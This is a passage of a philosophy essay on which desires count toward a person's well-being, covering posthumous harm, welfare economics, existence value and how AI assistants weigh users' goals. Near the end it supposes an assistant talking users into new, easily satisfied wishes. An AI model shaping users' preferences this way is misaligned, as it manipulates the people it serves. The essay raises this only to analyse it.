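Desires about one's children raise the same issue. Von Kriegstein says most people agree that taking pleasure in his children's prospering makes him better off. Every view in the table can accept that, but they disagree about whether the prospering adds anything to the pleasure. Suppose two mothers each have a son overseas who writes home honestly every month, and both sons are well when they post their latest letters. The next day, one son has an accident that leaves him in constant pain. Both mothers die a few days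 later, content, before any news could reach them. If each wanted her son to thrive with a strength of 8, the unrestricted theory gives one mother +8 and the other −8. On the Success Theory, there is no difference between them, since neither made any mistake as a parent.

People might say of the mother whose son was hurt that at least she never knew, which suggests that the harm to her would have come from knowing. Nagel's reply about betrayal was that discovering it makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. That reply has less force here. When a man is miserable to learn that his friends despise him, the natural explanation is that their contempt is bad for him. But a mother's grief at learning that her son is in pain makes sense simply because the pain is bad for her son, even if the accident did her no harm apart from the grief.

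A fan's joy doesn't have that kind of explanation, because fans don't usually celebrate a win for being good for the players. They say "we won", as if they had a share in it. Heathwood's example is therefore harder for the restricted theories than the example of a child, even though a child matters far more. A theorist who counts what people want for their own sake can reply that fans often want the win partly for themselves.

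The disagreement about children might be easier to settle if we consider a parent who has had no part in the child's life. Suppose a man learned thirty years ago that he had a daughter, whom another family had already adopted. He has never met her, but he has always wanted her to do well, and the woman who raised her wants it just as much. If the daughter's success benefits people simply because they want it, it benefits these two equally, apart from any pleasure it gives them. That seems doubtful, because the woman spent years raising the girl and has a relationship with her, while the man is in much the same position as Parfit with the stranger. If the woman does gain more, it is probably because of what she has shared with her daughter and done for her. A theory that counts goals or relationships explains this better than one that counts every desire.

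### Whether death makes a difference

Parfit thinks that a Success Theorist should count some events after a person's death as affecting how well that person's life went. The exile who failed as a parent has a worse life even though he never learns what became of his children. Now suppose their lives go badly only after he dies. If asked, he would have said he wanted it to be true even after his death that he was a successful parent. Parfit argues that death only guarantees that the man will never find out, so anyone who thinks his ignorance made no difference while he was alive can't say that his death does.

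Overvold took the opposite view. He found it hard to see how anything that happens after a person stops existing could contribute to that person's self-interest, and his existence condition rules out such benefits.

Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, shows why Overvold's position can survive Parfit's argument. The living exile lacks only knowledge of what has happened, while the dead man has also lost the desire and no longer exists. A philosopher can therefore accept that people can be harmed without ever noticing, but insist that someone must exist to be harmed. Epicurus raised this difficulty about death itself, and it applies equally to events after death.

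Defenders of posthumous harm usually answer that the harm belongs to the time when the person was alive and had the desire. Heathwood's example is Zed, who wants to be cremated. If he is buried instead, it turns out that he had a frustrated desire all along. Heathwood thinks this is no stranger than an ordinary case, even if it may sound as though the burial changes the past. If Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last but smokes again in five years, it will turn out that today's was not her last, though nothing about today will have changed.

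The loss of the desire is a more serious problem. Brandt imagined that his son, at six, wanted to ride a roller coaster to celebrate turning fifty. If the son no longer wants to by then, nobody thinks his childhood wish affects what is good for him. A defender of Parfit could say that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it at the time. Heathwood then supposes that the boy would have insisted on the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty. It still seems implausible that missing the ride would harm him at all.

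Perhaps the son's wish lapses because he changed his mind, whereas the dead haven't changed theirs. But Heathwood thinks we could still ignore the wish if the son had lost it by hitting his head. Another possibility is that frustrating an old desire harms people, but the harm lies in the past and no longer gives anyone a reason to act. That would deal with the roller coaster case, but it would also mean that the harm to Zed gave nobody a reason to cremate him.

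People might still have other reasons to respect his wishes. Heathwood points out that burying him could break a promise or violate his rights even if it doesn't make his life go worse. The practice of carrying out wills is therefore weak evidence that the dead can be better or worse off.

### Choo on desires about the past and the future

The concurrence condition rules out posthumous benefits, but it also rules out any benefit from a desire about something already over. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, tries to keep the first result and avoid the second. Helen enjoyed singing karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty, when she cares about it. Gary wants to live in Japan when he is twenty-one,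 but later in his twenties he loses all interest. When he is thirty, his company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks living there does not satisfy his old desire in a way that benefits him at any time.

On Choo's view, then, a satisfied desire about the past benefits people while they have it, but a desire about the future does not benefit them if they have lost it by the time its object comes about. Two principles support this difference:

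1. A person benefits at a time only if they have the relevant desire at that time.
2. A person benefits at a time only if every condition for the benefit has been met by then.

At fifty, Helen has the desire, and the good singing has already happened. At twenty-one, Gary has the desire but hasn't yet lived in Japan, and at thirty he lives there but no longer wants to. He never meets both principles at the same time. The same is true of anyone whose wish comes true only after they die.

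A defender of posthumous benefit could reply that Gary's desire was already satisfied at twenty-one, because it was already true that he would live in Japan. Choo answers a similar suggestion with the example of Eve, who in 2025 wants to be pregnant in 2026, and then is. If being true in advance were enough, one could say that her desire was satisfied in 1999, when it was already true that she would want this in 2025 and that it would happen. But in 1999 she had neither the desire nor the pregnancy.

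The concurrence condition also satisfies both principles, so Choo needs a separate argument against it. He imagines being in Singapore while his wife, an astronaut, cheats on him on the moon. A desire theorist will say that this is bad for him despite the distance, and Choo thinks distance in time shouldn't automatically prevent a benefit or harm either. Ben Bradley objects that people have good and bad years but do not speak of being well off at one place and badly off at another. Choo replies that whether someone benefits *at* a place or time is a different question from whether they can benefit from something distant.

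Choo admits that not everyone shares his judgements about Helen and Gary. His principles also don't quite address Parfit's claim that the failed parent had a worse *life*, not that he was worse off at any particular moment. Choo rejects benefits that have no date, partly because it would be odd for a desire and an event that both have dates to produce a benefit that has none. A defender of Parfit might accept this oddity, since an undertaking that lasts for decades can fail without there being a particular day on which it failed.

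Judy's institution collapsed a month before she died, and she never knew. Suppose it had collapsed a month after her death. On Parfit's view, the difference in timing hardly matters. If Choo's view treats harms like benefits, the earlier collapse harms her and the later one does not. This boundary looks arbitrary, but the harm need not drop suddenly at death. If a frustrated desire of strength 9 lowers her well-being by 9 for each month she lives after the collapse, then a collapse a month before her death lowers it by 9, one a day before lowers it by about 0.3, and one after her death does not lower it at all.

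This makes sense if what matters is whether people have what they want while they want it. But if thirty years of work came to nothing on her last day, 0.3 seems far too low. If what matters is how her work turned out, the date of her death should make little difference. That explanation supports posthumous benefits for people who have put a great deal into something, but not for people who merely wished for it.

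Choo's answer also leaves much of the scope problem unsolved. On its own, it implies that a person doesn't benefit from the satisfaction of a wish that people in the 29th century flourish, because the person will be dead by then. But it would count someone as benefiting from a present wish that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, if blue was in fact his favourite. A theorist who accepts Choo's view needs some other restriction to exclude that wish.

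### Whether the problem is fatal

According to von Kriegstein, Richard Arneson has gone furthest in declaring the scope problem unsolvable and a fatal flaw in theories of this kind. Von Kriegstein also cites Sumner and Stephen Darwall, from whom he takes the problem's name. In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) insists that a theory of well-being must not assume from the start that helping others is always best for the helper, since that would be a surprising discovery.

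The worry is that a desire theorist can't separate a person's own good from what else they care about without already knowing what well-being is. In 1989, for example, Arneson himself defined welfare as the satisfaction of self-interested preferences, meaning what people want with respect to their own advantage. But a person's advantage is just their well-being, so this definition is circular in the way Heathwood feared when he discussed desires that "directly concern" a person.

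Relying on a prior idea of well-being is a problem only when a theory uses the very idea it is supposed to explain. Philosophers can safely rely on judgements about well-being to test a theory against cases like the stranger or the deceived businessman. Heathwood argues, about posthumous harm, that we can't simply find the true theory and then apply it to the dead, because we may need to decide what to say about the dead in order to find the true theory. He recommends adjusting theories and judgements to each other until they fit. Defenders of every theory of well-being have to do this.

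Several of the restrictions avoid this circularity. We can find out whether an outcome requires someone's existence, or whether they have worked towards it, without any view about what is good for them. Barrett's restriction avoids it too, if he is right that wanting something for one's own sake doesn't mean wanting it as something good for oneself. So a line can be drawn without circularity, but each line so far gives at least one verdict that seems wrong, and a philosopher who adjusts the line to fix that verdict may have no other reason for the adjustment.

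This does not show that the problem is unsolvable. The failure of past attempts is some evidence that no simple test will work, but relevance to well-being may instead be a matter of degree, as von Kriegstein thinks, or some of the judgements may be mistaken. Whether the flaw is fatal also depends on what the other theories have to accept to avoid it.

### What the rival theories pay

Hedonism gives the simplest answer to the stranger case. A recovery Parfit never hears about brings him no pleasure, so it doesn't make him better off. But hedonism also implies that the deceived businessman is no worse off for being deceived, and Robert Nozick's experience machine makes the problem with this view even clearer. The machine could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Many people think they would be better off really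 doing these things, even if it felt exactly the same.

Fred Feldman's version of hedonism avoids some of this problem by making the value of a pleasure depend on whether what the person is pleased about is true. The undeceived businessman is then better off than the deceived one. But suppose Parfit is confident that the stranger will recover, and takes pleasure in the thought. The value of his pleasure then depends on whether the stranger recovers, so the remote event still affects Parfit's well-being.

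An objective list theorist can say that a stranger's recovery is not on the list of things that are good for Parfit. The theorist can also explain the businessman's case directly, since Parfit includes betrayal and deception among the bad things such a list might contain. But these lists can have a scope problem too. Many include knowledge, and some might count false belief as bad. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the following year. If false belief is bad and Tarantino doesn't win, Walken's life contained one more bad thing. An objective list theorist who finds this as odd as the stranger case has to say which beliefs matter.

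The more general drawback, as the example of Henry and his insect textbook showed, is that something can be good for people who have no interest in it.

Hybrid theories are meant to avoid this by requiring both a good thing and a favourable attitude. In a passage that Arneson quotes, Parfit suggests that what is good for someone is to be engaged in activities such as gaining knowledge or loving, and to want strongly to be so engaged. The stranger's recovery doesn't count on this view because the person who wants it isn't engaged in it. If a hybrid theory required only that people want something worthwhile and get it, the recovery would count, since it is well worth wanting. So a hybrid theory, like a desire theory, needs an account of which goods belong to a person. It also implies that pleasure in many things that aren't on its list of goods has no value for people, however much they enjoy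 them.

Only plain hedonism avoids the scope problem entirely, because it counts only what is within the person's own experience. Anyone who thinks the businessman's life went worse for him must accept, whatever their theory, that some events outside his experience affect his well-being and others don't.

### What laypeople judge

Von Kriegstein calls it desperate to accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, because the contrary intuition is robust and widely shared. But the evidence about what people outside philosophy think concerns other cases. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues ran two online experiments for *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, comparing hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective success. In the first, 1,253 participants each read one of 27 short stories about Richard, a painter, investor or footballer. The stories varied how happy he was, how closely his career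 matched what he wanted, or how much he achieved. Participants rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7.

The average rating rose between the low and high versions of all three factors, from 3.86 to 6.68 for happiness, from 5.42 to 6.71 for achievement and from 5.59 to 6.55 for Richard getting what he wanted. However, he was rated no lower when he had a career he had never wanted than when he had no preference at all (5.56).

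The second experiment, with 1,128 participants, compared happiness with the other two factors. In one version of a story, Jenny was a cheerful ballet teacher in a small town who had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she had become one and was miserable. Across this and similar stories about other careers, characters who were happy but lacked what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, while those who had what they wanted but were unhappy received 3.71. Happy characters without success averaged 5.02, and successful but unhappy ones 3.89. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that the characters may not have been as satisfied or successful as they were happy, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much each factor matters.

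Neither experiment tested remote desires. Every desire in the stories was about the character's own career and way of life, and the characters knew whether they had what they wanted. The results suggest that laypeople care about more than happiness, but don't show where they would draw the line between relevant and irrelevant desires. Philosophers seem to see well-being differently from laypeople. In a 2020 survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53% of philosophers accepted an objective list theory, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism.

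An earlier experiment came closer to the question about death. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) asked 68 American students to rate lives from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and dies admired. His life averaged 86.0 for goodness, but only 57.9 when people learned after his death that the drug caused serious birth defects. In another, José, a political activist, dies in prison after forty years. His life averaged 24.6, but 46.1 when he became a national hero after his death.

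These shifts are uncertain support for Parfit's view of the failed parent, because the students also changed their ratings of how much happiness the lives contained. Alex's happiness rating fell from 84.8 to 71.7, though nothing that happened after his death could have made him less happy while he was alive. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the new ending may have changed how the students saw the whole story, or that the students couldn't set aside what they knew but Alex didn't. The question about goodness, which asked how good each life was "for you personally", was also broad enough that a student could have given Alex a lower rating for the harm his drug did to others. The students' religiosity had almost no correlation with the shifts, but nobody asked them whether they believed in an afterlife.

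Alex and José had both devoted their lives to the work that later failed or succeeded, so their stories test projects rather than idle wishes. Researchers do not appear to have asked laypeople about anyone in Parfit's position. A simple study could describe a well-wisher who never learns what happened to a sick stranger, tell some participants that the stranger recovered and others that the stranger died, and ask how well life went for the well-wisher. Other versions could have the well-wisher pay for the treatment, or make the patient the well-wisher's child.

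## Counting desires about others in economics and utilitarian sums

Economists and utilitarians add up well-being across people to compare policies, so counting remote desires can affect who gets what. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine, which would give Ben 5 units of benefit or Cal 7. Three strangers each want Ben to have it, with a strength of 1, and they will never learn what the doctor does. If every satisfied desire counts, treating Ben scores 5 + 3 = 8 and treating Cal scores 7, so the dose goes to Ben. If desires about other people's lives don't count, the scores are 5 and 7, so it goes to Cal. These totals leave out frustrated desires. If all the desires count and each stranger loses 1 when Cal gets the dose, the scores are 8 for Ben and 4 for Cal.

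Lukas could say of Parfit that the stranger's recovery did him only a negligible amount of good. In a sum across people, negligible amounts add up. Let *r* be the relevance factor of each well-wisher's desire and *k* the number of well-wishers. Ben gets the dose whenever

5 + *rk* > 7, that is, whenever *k* > 2/*r*

If *r* is only 0.01, 201 well-wishers are enough. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, suggests that sensible people give desires about distant matters such low priority that these desires hardly affect their utility, so a special restriction may be unnecessary. But he still excludes these desires when adding up utility for society. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains why a discount isn't enough. However heavily a theory discounts a prejudiced majority's hostility to a minority, that hostility will outweigh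 the minority's suffering if the majority is large enough.

### Dworkin's charge of double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences about what other people should get. In an example that Chang quotes, a state law school excludes Black applicants. A white applicant's preference for the policy is personal if he favours it because it improves his own chances, and external if he favours it out of contempt for Black people. External preferences can also be kind. The strangers' wish that Ben get the medicine is external even if they simply came to like him.

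Dworkin called including such preferences a form of double counting. Ben's need for the medicine is counted once as his own 5 units, and again through three people who want him to have it. Cal needs it more, but only his own 7 units count in his favor. What people get then depends partly on how much others like them. Dworkin thought this spoiled the main attraction of utilitarianism, that it treats everyone's wishes equally.

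H. L. A. Hart objected that the sum doesn't count anyone's preference twice. Ben has one desire and the strangers have three others, and leaving theirs out fails to treat them as equals. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was meant to summarise his argument, not to make it. He also replied that preferences are not like votes. A stranger who uses their only vote on Ben has no say if officials discard it, but a stranger who wants Ben to have the medicine also has desires about their own health and work, which still count in full.

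Hart is right about the arithmetic, so Dworkin needs another reason to exclude the strangers' wishes. He argued that a utilitarian can't consistently give weight to a Nazi's preference that Jews get less because of who they are, since utilitarianism implies that the Nazi's theory of justice is false. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. A utilitarian could think a political view false and still count the satisfaction of people who hold it, although policy would then depend on how popular false views were. The argument also doesn't apply to the three strangers, who may have no theory about what Ben deserves. Chang would exclude their wishes because favouring one person over another conflicts with the equal concern that he takes to be the point of the utilitarian sum.

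### Harsanyi's exclusions

Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants, after correcting for mistakes of fact and reasoning. Yet he excluded desires based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the social sum, even when they involve no mistake. He thought utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

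This rule excludes the strangers' wishes if they want Ben to have the dose because they hate Cal, but not if they want it because they are fond of Ben, since Harsanyi at first classed altruistic preferences as personal. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that the sum should leave out all external preferences, including kind ones. Anyone applying Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that serve people's preferences, including those about others, must make the same choice.

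These exclusions concern what society should take into account, while Parfit and Overvold were asking what is good for a person, and the answers can differ. Suppose Dee loves tormenting her brother. Her desire is about something she does, so the Success Theory counts its satisfaction as good for her, but Harsanyi would leave it out of the sum. With the three strangers, a Success Theorist doesn't need a principle of fairness, because the strangers gain nothing that could be added to the sum when Ben gets the dose.

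That is a simpler explanation than double counting, but it doesn't fully protect Cal. Suppose the strangers will hear the news, and each will get 1 unit of pleasure if Ben has the dose. Even a hedonist must count that pleasure, so Ben wins again by 8 to 7. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, would count the happiness people get from seeing others happy, but argues that also counting their pure concern for others' welfare is multiple counting. Cal could still reasonably complain that he is losing the medicine because he is less popular than Ben, even though the strangers' gain is real. Anyone who accepts that complaint needs Dworkin's restriction, or something like it, in addition to a theory of well-being.

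### Leaving out what people care about

The main objection to all these restrictions is that they exclude real desires, which often matter more to people than the ones that remain. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather see 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or get an important boost to your career. You could choose the forest without thinking that it would do you more good. But a government that considered only your well-being would act as if you cared more about your career. Sobel thinks much of the appeal of promoting people's well-being comes from assuming that it coincides with what matters to them. When the two differ, it is less obvious why only well-being should count.

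But counting every desire can be unfair to the people with the kindest ones. Sobel discusses Allan Gibbard's example of Iago and Desdemona dividing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if the rest were going to waste, but she says she wants an even split because it would be fair. Splitting the difference between their preferences gives Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter. If she accepts this as morally correct and adopts it as her new preference, splitting the difference again leaves her with an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, admitted in reply to Gibbard that penalising altruists hardly seems reasonable, but that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

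Sobel proposes that informed people should decide which of their concerns get weight, knowing how the procedure will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona could then ask for the whole cake and leave fairness to the procedure, which would give her half. Some of the strangers might withdraw their wishes about Ben once they understood that his need was already in the sum, though others might not. The proposal gives each person a fixed share of weight, so a stranger who used some of it on Ben would have less for their own needs. Preferences would then be more like votes, and Hart's complaint about discarding them would be stronger.

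Sobel recognises that the result would no longer be a sum of well-being. Someone who wants to achieve a goal without help might give it no weight in the procedure, even though achieving it would make their life go better.

### Sympathy and commitment

Economists often use people's choices to infer how much those people benefit. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that this inference can fail because people have different kinds of motive. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list them as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, quotes Sen's example of torture. Your motive is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if knowing this doesn't make you feel any worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to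 stop it.

Suppose Priya and Tom each give £100 to a campaign against torture. Priya has been sleeping badly since she read about torture, and giving brings her relief. Tom sleeps well, but he gives because he thinks he ought to, and he has to cancel a weekend away that he was looking forward to. If choices revealed welfare, giving would have made both of them better off. That may be true of Priya, but Tom's choice gives no reason to think it is true of him. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that a choice may be a compromise among various considerations, "of which personal welfare may be just one".

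Even Priya's choice is an unreliable measure. She might have been willing to pay only £30 for a good night's sleep and given the other £70 because torture is wrong. Sobel adds that being pained by other people's pain is often already a moral response, so her distress and conscience may be hard to separate. Schmidtz disputes Sen's further claim that acting from sympathy is egoistic. He argues that whether an act is egoistic depends on what the preference is for, not whose it is. If he is right, Priya may be giving entirely for the victims' sake, with her relief as a side effect.

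In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. In his view, preferences are only evidence of what benefits people, and they are good evidence only when people choose with their own benefit in mind and are good judges of it. By that standard, Priya's gift is weak evidence that she benefits, and Tom's is hardly evidence that he does.

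In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner link preferences more closely to well-being, but they count only preferences that are both informed and self-interested. They would therefore not treat Tom's £100 as a measure of benefit to him. They then face the scope problem, because they have to say which preferences are self-interested. Hausman doesn't have to build the answer into a definition of well-being, but anyone who uses his approach still has to judge, case by case, whether people were aiming at their own good.

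### Existence value and the Exxon Valdez

The problem has practical consequences when governments put a monetary value on things that most people will never use. Economists use the term existence value for what people would pay for a place or a species to survive, apart from any use they might make of it. The survival of a distant bay has no market price, so economists estimate its existence value by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay.

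In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the State of Alaska, estimated the loss to Americans who had no plans to go there. For their 1992 report, interviewers questioned 1,043 people from a national sample in their homes. They described the damage, using maps and photographs, and then a plan to use escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if their household had to pay a one-time tax, set at $10, $30, $60 or $120 for different people. They then asked again with a higher amount if the person had said yes, or a lower one if the person had said no.

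About two thirds of respondents voted for the plan at $10, and about a third at $120. Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $31. Multiplying this by roughly 91 million households gives a total of about $2.8 billion.

Critics doubted that answers to such questions measure anything stable. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If they had been valuing the birds, they would presumably have offered much more to save a hundred times as many. They may instead have been expressing general approval of protecting birds, or paying for the satisfaction of doing something good. In 1993 a panel convened by the US government and chaired by Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could still provide a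 reliable enough starting point for assessing damages in court.

Better surveys can't show whether the payment measures a benefit to the payer. Suppose a woman in Ohio really would pay $31 to protect the Sound, but would never learn what happened to it. Its survival benefits her on the unrestricted theory but not on the Success Theory. On Barrett's view, it depends on whether she wants it partly for her own sake, which the survey didn't measure. If she is like Tom, the $31 measures how much she would give up for the Sound rather than how much she would benefit from it.

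Chang cites economists on both sides. Paul Milgrom argued that cost-benefit analysis should leave out ethical and altruistic values. Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska study, thought that people should decide for themselves what they value. He observed that when Catholics ate fish out of duty, no economist estimating the demand for fish proposed leaving them out. But that comparison is about demand, and economists can ignore people's reasons for buying fish when predicting how much they will buy, but not when working out how much better off the fish made them.

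One argument for excluding altruistic payments is that surveys can easily record an altruist's concern for the benefits to others but miss the concern for their costs. Suppose a project would bring a fishing village 5 units of benefit but cost it 6, and an outsider cares about the villagers' welfare half as much as they do. If analysts add only the outsider's pleasure at the benefit, the total is 5 + 2.5 − 6 = 1.5, and the project seems worthwhile. But the outsider also cares about the cost to the villagers, and including that gives 5 + 2.5 − 6 − 3 = −1.5. Without the outsider, the total is 5 − 6 = −1, so counting the outsider's concern for the villagers' overall welfare makes the net loss larger here but doesn't change the verdict.

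Existence value is different if people want a wild place to survive whether or not anyone else benefits. The amounts they would pay don't reflect gains to others that the sum already includes, so counting them isn't double counting. Leaving them out can also lead an analyst to recommend against a plan that every household in a town wants. For example, 100 households might each be willing to pay $31 to protect a bay that none of them will visit, at a cost of $20 each. If the amounts they would pay count as benefits, the plan is worth $3,100 − $2,000 = $1,100. If not, it loses $2,000.

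Nobody in the town is in Cal's position, because no household objects to the plan. Chang argues that a theory of social welfare can give priority to preferences that everyone shares and use principles of fairness only when preferences conflict. Such a theory would exclude the strangers' wishes about Ben but still let the town protect its bay. Adler and Posner could also allow the plan, because they regard cost-benefit analysis as a guide to overall well-being and accept that well-being isn't the only thing that matters morally. On either approach, the households' willingness to pay can justify the plan even if the plan doesn't benefit them.

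Official guidance in the United States counts existence value without settling whether it benefits the payer. Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, includes it among the values that people can place on things they will never use. The Office replaced the circular in 2023, but an executive order of January 2025 directed it to bring back the 2003 version. That version notes an argument that agencies needn't measure general concern for others, because it adds equally to benefits and costs. If there is evidence of selective altruism, which favours some people over others as the three strangers favour Ben, the circular tells agencies to consider it in both benefits and costs, whereas Dworkin would have told them to ignore it.

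## Which of a user's goals benefit the user when an AI assistant achieves them

People ask AI assistants for help with their own careers, their children's problems and causes that will never affect them. When the assistant succeeds, the user gets something they wanted, but whether they are also better off depends on which desires bear on well-being. Developers have to give assistants some guidance on this before philosophers agree.

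### What developers ask of their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Claude should consider both what a user wants from a particular exchange and the deeper goal behind the request. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. It should follow standards the user hasn't stated, such as keeping to the same programming language, and respect the user's right to decide "about things within their own life and purview". It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, not just their immediate interests.

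Requests, goals and unstated standards can concern anything the user cares about, but flourishing is about the user's own good. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to flourishing by drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, for example that flattery and manipulation do damage and that moralising is disrespectful. They don't base this guidance on a theory of well-being.

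OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach and, in a passage quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". What matters to people includes more than what is good for them, so the description covers a wish for a stranger's recovery as well as a wish for a promotion.

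*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warnings against two opposite mistakes. A model can aim only at immediate approval, which fails people in situations they didn't foresee, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants, which substitutes its judgement for theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

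Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. The angry email seems easy for this reason, because someone who regrets sending it has often damaged both their own interests and whatever they were angry about. A harder case for a model is a user who thinks carefully and still wants something that will make her own life worse.

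These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

### Preferences and well-being in alignment research

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise people's preferences. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the machine should be uncertain about what those preferences are, since people can't fully state them. He counts everything a person cares about as a preference, however far in the future, so his machine would help with remote goals too.

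Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, separates a person's own well-being from their concern for others. For someone who cares about one other person, his formula amounts to:

*U* = *w* + *C* × *w*′

Here *U* is how well things go by the person's preferences, *w* is their well-being, *w*′ is the other person's well-being, and *C* is how much they care about the other person. If *C* is zero, the person is selfish, and if it is negative, they want the other person to suffer.

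Suppose a woman's *C* for her brother is 0.5, and she can give up 3 units of her own well-being to raise his by 8. Her *U* rises by 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1, so she wants to help him even though her own well-being, *w*, falls. The formula therefore allows the kind of sacrifice that Overvold thought many desire theories made impossible. A machine that maximised *U* would help her make this sacrifice, which a machine that maximised *w* would try to prevent.

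Russell adds terms for envy and pride, because people also care how they compare with others. If *E* and *P* are the strengths of a person's envy and pride, then:

*U* = *w* + *C* × *w*′ − *E*(*w*′ − *w*) + *P*(*w* − *w*′) = (1 + *E* + *P*)*w* + (*C* − *E* − *P*)*w*′

So envy and pride lower the weight a person gives to someone else's well-being, just as malice does. If the woman's *E* and *P* are each 0.4, her brother's well-being has a weight of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and she would prefer him to be a little worse off. A machine could satisfy her wish to do better than her brother simply by making him poorer, even though the wish sounds like one about her own life.

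The formula doesn't solve the scope problem, because someone still has to decide what belongs in *w*. On the unrestricted theory, her satisfied desires about her brother are already part of her own well-being, so the formula would count her concern for him twice. It also has no term for something like a wetland, which people may want to survive whether or not its survival benefits anyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people with a stake in those standards should agree on them. They criticise the assumption that preferences are the basic standard, and they oppose the view that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. Lawyers already follow roughly this kind of role-based standard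 when they pursue their clients' lawful aims and warn them about the risks, and they can do both without a theory of well-being.

Preferences can also change while people use these systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment just means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that shapes what they want. This is a more realistic form of the problem of Kate and the red tree, because an assistant could talk a user into new wishes that were easy to satisfy, without needing a pill.

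In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* on users' well-being, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) hold that assistants should not harm it, but take no position on whether assistants should generally aim to raise it. They also discuss which idea of well-being developers should use, what data could stand in for it and how much users' preferences should matter. If a user knowingly gives something up for other people, an assistant that helps her do so helps make her worse off, so a sensible rule against harm would have to allow for losses that people choose.

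### What people ask for and how use affects them

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and about two thirds of the writing requests asked the model to work on text the user supplied.

These categories don't show how many of the users' goals were remote. A request to improve a letter counts as writing whether the letter is a job application or a plea to protect a wetland. Someone who asks about a rare disease may have it, or may have just met a stranger who does. To count the remote goals, researchers would have to ask users for whose sake they wanted the help.

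In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have different kinds of conversation with it. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to socialise less with other people and to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

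Loneliness matters on nearly any theory of well-being, so developers can act on evidence about it without settling the scope problem. But this evidence can't show whether users benefit from remote events. If a stranger recovers and the user never hears about it, the user will give the same answers to a questionnaire whether or not the recovery was good for her.

### One user with five goals

Suppose an assistant helps a woman called Ruth with five things she wants, and all of them come about.

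- She has spent years writing essays and wants a magazine to publish them, with a strength of 8. She wants this for her own sake. The assistant finds a magazine that does.
- She wants her unemployed son to find work, with a strength of 9, of which 6 is for his sake and 3 for her own. She and the assistant spend weeks on his applications, and he gets a job.
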